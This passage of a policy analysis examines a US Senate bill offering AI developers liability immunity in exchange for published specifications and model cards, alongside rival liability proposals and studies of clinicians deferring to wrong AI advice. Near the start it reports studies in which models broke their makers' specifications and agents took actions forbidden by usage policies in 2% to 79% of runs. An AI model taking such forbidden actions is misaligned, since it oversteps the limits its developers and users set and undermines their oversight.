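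These figures probably overstate the problem. Rhodes and Singer found that their method tended to strip qualifications from the rules, which made violations look more frequent. GPT-4o's violation rate also ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% depending on the AI judge, although the Claude models did better under every judge. Part of OpenAI's disadvantage comes from its document, since the Claude models broke OpenAI's hard constraints in about 19% of tests.

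Similar doubts apply to agents. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* compared models' actions with their makers' usage policies, which are rules for customers. The share of runs in which a model took a forbidden action ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3.

Sometimes the rules in a specification conflict, and no answer can follow them all. Xie and colleagues confirmed five contradictions in OpenAI's specification. Under one rule, the model should change only the parts of a text that the user asked it to change, while under another it should provide working code. If a user asks it only to add comments to a broken program, it cannot follow both. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 300,000 queries in which principles conflicted, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in specifications.

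A lawyer who reads a specification therefore learns how the developer wants the product to behave, but the product may behave differently. The model card and the notice of failure modes should be more useful, but only if they are accurate. Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has warned that model cards may create a false sense of security when nobody outside the company audits them. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes outside examinations of frontier AI, with the government as a backstop.

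Before Lummis introduced the bill, the AI Futures Project conceded that companies could lie about their prompts, but argued that regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, and that protected whistleblowers could expose the lies. The bill adds another deterrent, because a developer that knowingly falsified its model card could lose the immunity.

That reply covers lies but not honest mistakes. A developer whose sloppy testing overstates its product's accuracy may mislead thousands of radiologists in good faith, and Bullock's objection still applies to that developer. Chan suggests hardware that digitally certifies which system prompt is in use, so that outsiders could compare it with the published one, but this would not show whether the model card's accuracy figures were right.

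### Dean Ball's compulsory alternative

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump administration, drafted a statute that would remove Kokotajlo's opt-out. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require any developer with at least 25 million monthly US users to publish a specification if minors might foreseeably use its products. Developers of language models designed mainly for children would have to publish one regardless of size.

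The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the duty through civil penalties and court orders, so it could act before anyone was hurt. Developers would have to update the specification at least once a year and before any material change to a product's features or intended use. They would also have to keep a public archive of every earlier version. Ball would allow redactions for public safety, cybersecurity and national security as well as trade secrets, but the developer would have to keep an unredacted copy for five years. The RISE Act doesn't require developers to keep an unredacted copy, so a court examining an old redaction might find the original text gone.

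Ball's specification is a readable account of the rules a product should follow, their order of priority, and their role in training. Ball's list of required contents omits the system prompt and the guidance to human raters, so the RISE Act requires more in this respect.

Developers would get no immunity in return. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball argues that existing liability law will probably work well for at least the next few years, though it may eventually need major changes. The draft would instead pause new state rules about developers' models for three years in four areas, including mental health and disclosure. Ordinary negligence and product liability suits could continue.

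The two proposals also apply to different companies. Ball's would cover ChatGPT whether or not OpenAI wanted legal protection. It would not require a start-up that sells scan software to a few hundred hospitals to publish a specification, but the RISE Act would give that start-up a reason to do so.

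## The case for and against granting the immunity

Lummis's case for the bill rests on four claims:

1. Fear of lawsuits keeps useful AI tools from professionals.
2. Professionals are the people best placed to catch the tools' errors.
3. The documents that developers would publish help professionals catch them.
4. The safety gained from disclosure exceeds the safety lost when developers no longer face negligence suits.

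The findings in the U.S. Congress text never compare what disclosure would add to safety with what immunity would take away.

Few organizations seem to have taken a public position on the bill by name. The AI LEAD Act takes the opposite approach, and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, has endorsed it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The association's members earn their living from suits like the ones Lummis's bill would bar. *From Principles to Policy* (Branch, 2025), written on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen, criticized proposals for "broad immunity to AI developers."

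### Whether lawsuits keep useful tools away

Delaying a diagnostic tool can hurt patients too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. If fear of lawsuits holds back a tool that would prevent even 1% of that harm, the delay hurts 5,000 people a year, and none of them can sue because the product never went on sale.

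Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. The worry about open source is reasonable, since a developer that gives its model away earns nothing from it to pay damages with and cannot monitor how hospitals use it. But Kahn is discussing a possible expansion of liability, which doesn't show that current law is having these effects. Courts have been reluctant to apply strict liability to health software, and a bill meant to prevent that expansion could have done so without restricting negligence suits.

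*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes rapid adoption of AI across the economy, including on Wall Street, even though few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes harm. This evidence is indirect because most of these users are not licensed professionals, but it suggests that unclear liability does not stop companies from selling AI or customers from buying it. A developer that expects most plaintiffs to lose may even find the unclear law reassuring.

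The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new AI rules and now treats developers' exposure to liability as useful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Whether professionals catch the errors

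Who is best placed to catch an error depends on the error. A lawyer can find out in minutes that a cited case does not exist, but a radiologist who is told that a scan is clear has to find a tumor that the software missed. A doctor knows the patient's history and other test results, which the developer never will, but the developer can see patterns that no single doctor can, such as a product missing the same kind of tumor in dozens of hospitals.

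Experiments suggest that doctors often fail at this. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports what it calls the clearest experimental estimate, from an older study by Dratsch and colleagues. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

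| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study measures how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from AI. Better models since then therefore do not make it obsolete. But according to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice. Three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, probably far more than a hospital would knowingly accept. If errors were rarer, fewer patients would be harmed, though radiologists might also check less carefully.

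*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice lowered their accuracy below baseline. People also defer more to software when its output is harder to check independently. This weakens the bill's main argument, because a professional's review matters most when the error is hard to spot.

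The law professor Ryan Abbott raises a different problem, that a doctor working with AI can do worse than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomized trial that supports this. Fifty physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those with only ordinary resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

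The trial does not show how many of the model's mistakes the doctors caught, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from examining a patient. Involving a doctor could lower the average score and still prevent a few disasters. But the bill grants immunity only when a professional uses the product. For tasks that AI does better alone, this would give developers a legal reason to keep a doctor involved even if patients would be safer without one.

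A court may also reject the argument that users can check AI output themselves. A German court did so in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The comparison with the bill is loose because doctors, unlike search engine users, have training and a professional duty to check.

### How much the documents would help

A warning is most useful before anyone reads a scan. If a hospital learns that a product misses tumors in images from older machines, it can buy a different product or send those images to two radiologists. The warning is probably less useful to a radiologist who read it months ago and is now on the hundredth scan of the day.

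Researchers have tried giving doctors more immediate help by attaching a reason to each piece of AI advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, these explanations do not consistently make doctors less likely to accept wrong advice, and they occasionally increase trust in it. The bill's notice of failure modes might work better because doctors can learn from it when to doubt the product's answer, whereas an explanation supports that answer. The mammogram study did not test such a notice, so the notice's value is uncertain even when its contents are accurate. When they are inaccurate, Bullock's objection about unaudited model cards applies.

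The notice could also make the radiologist easier to sue. If it lists 30 failure modes and the radiologist overlooks one, the patient can argue that the radiologist ignored a clear warning.

### What happens without negligence suits

Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, objects that professionals would carry most of the risk under the bill. Malpractice law already puts much of the risk on them, and in some states a negligent doctor would also have to pay the immune developer's share of the damages. Malpractice insurance would spread that cost among doctors, but neither the doctor nor the insurer can retrain the model.

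Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Suppose a $200,000 test would reveal a flaw that will otherwise injure one patient. A developer that expects to pay $600,000 for that injury saves money by running the test. An immune developer saves $200,000 by skipping it, unless its customers demand the test or its competitors report similar tests in their model cards.

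Weil and Arnold (2025) make the general argument for liability in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, their comments on a report about the most advanced AI models. They wrote two months before Lummis introduced her bill and do not address it. They compare liability to a carbon price. A developer that pays for each injury looks for the cheapest way to prevent one, just as a polluter that pays for each ton of carbon looks for the cheapest way to emit less. Lawmakers do not have to know in advance which precautions work, and the company pays more when the harm is greater.

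They also doubt that disclosure can replace liability. Decades of reasonably clear climate science did not align fossil fuel companies' incentives with the public interest, and publishing an AI system's risks may not change its developer's incentives either. They consider immunity in return for transparency alone historically unusual. Weil and Arnold would combine disclosure with liability, since a developer sued for negligence can already use good documentation as evidence of reasonable care.

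Part of their argument supports Lummis's proposal. They think excessive litigation is most worrying where injuries are common even when everyone takes proper care, as in health care, and they accept that there may be a case for limiting liability in such settings. But they also think liability is especially important for people who have no contract with the developer and so cannot bargain over the risk. Both points apply to the patient in the scan case. A cap on damages or a stricter standard of proof would address the worry about excessive litigation while leaving developers some reason to be careful.

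Shipkevich defends the immunity by arguing that developers cannot control how others use their products. This is a good reason not to blame a developer when a doctor uses a chest-scan product on knees, but existing law already lets the developer argue that the misuse caused the harm. The AI LEAD Act addresses the problem more directly by making a company that deploys an AI system liable if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Lummis's immunity is much broader than Shipkevich's argument justifies, because it also covers errors that occur when a radiologist uses the product as the developer intended.

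The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in a summary of its own model liability bill that developers of the most advanced models have exclusive control over design, training data and testing. It adds that they routinely use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. The institute is campaigning for more liability, but its point about control is hard to dispute for models that customers can use only through the developer's servers.

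### Which developers would opt in

A developer would publish the documents only if it expected to gain. Let *p* be the chance in a given year that it loses a lawsuit that the immunity would have blocked, *D* the cost of losing, and *C* the yearly cost of disclosure. The developer opts in when:

*p* × *D* > *C*

A developer that opts in avoids its expected liability but bears the cost of disclosure, which includes staff time, secrets that competitors could copy, and sales lost when customers read about the product's failures. For example, a start-up with a 10% chance each year of paying $600,000 would avoid an expected $60,000 a year. It would opt in if disclosure cost $40,000, but not if disclosing an embarrassing failure rate also lost it $100,000 in sales.

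Whether the firms with the most to hide seek immunity depends on what they are hiding. A secret instruction to promote the company's other products makes disclosure more damaging but does little to make immunity more valuable, so the company forgoes immunity, as Kokotajlo feared. A known safety flaw makes immunity more valuable because it makes lawsuits more likely, but disclosing it would reduce sales. If the company would lose more from reduced sales than it would gain from immunity, it keeps quiet and accepts the risk of being sued.

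The immunity may most benefit a developer that has barely tested its product, because that developer has few known failures to disclose and its undiscovered flaws make lawsuits more likely. Hospitals that read model cards could treat a sparse one as a warning sign and buy from another developer.

The more liability developers expect to avoid, the more reason they have to publish, but much of that liability is money that injured patients would otherwise receive or that doctors would not have to pay. If courts rarely hold developers liable, the immunity costs patients and doctors little but gives developers little reason to publish. The bill works best if developers greatly overestimate their risk or spend heavily on defending weak claims, because they would then publish in return for protection that costs patients little. Lummis's complaint about uncertainty fits that situation, but she has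 not shown that it is common.

### Whether the bill is a moratorium on state laws

The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* argues that Lummis's bill and another Senate bill function as a moratorium by "blocking states from passing and enforcing their own laws" on AI uses. It makes this claim in one sentence, without analyzing either bill.

Congress considered a real moratorium in 2025, which according to Branch would have frozen enforcement of state AI laws nationwide and was rejected by the Senate 99 to 1. Branch lists state laws on deepfakes, automated hiring, facial recognition and other biometric surveillance, and child safety. Lummis's bill would leave nearly all of these laws alone, because its preemption clause covers only claims against immune developers over errors in professional work. A state could still ban a harmful use of AI, regulate how doctors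 use it, or require developers to test their products before sale.

The AI Now Institute is right about a narrower group of laws. If a state passed a law letting patients sue the makers of diagnostic software without proving negligence, patients could not use it against an immune developer. State attorneys general might also lose some power, because the clause covers "any claim arising under State law" and is not limited to private plaintiffs. A developer could argue that it blocks a state's own civil suit over AI errors in a professional's work. A state could more easily defend a penalty for skipping a required test, because the offense would not depend on the product making an error.

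### Proposals to widen developers' liability

The Hawley-Murphy bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. That law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Under the "should have known" standard, carelessness would be enough for liability, whereas Lummis would excuse careless developers. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the patient in the scan case. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described the legislation as upcoming on the morning of 1 October, and Graham reported later that day that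 the senators had introduced it.

Trahan's CLAIM Act would go further by making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. It would help people harmed by an AI system they did not use themselves, as the patient in the scan case was. However, Wu describes it as a measure about AI agents, and software that only marks suspicious areas on a scan may not count as an agent. The Act was still a draft when Trahan released it on 7 October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

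Senate negotiators have also discussed a "duty of care" for AI developers. The phrase comes from negligence law, but here it seems closer to regulation. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that companies would have to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks", and that the government could block the release of some models. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Neither report mentions a right for injured people to sue.

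The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, it could fit the AI Now Institute's description better than Lummis's bill does. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the draft the following week. They had published no text by 14 September and do not appear to have introduced it since. None of the three proposals has become law, and their supporters would have to start again in the new Congress in January 2027.
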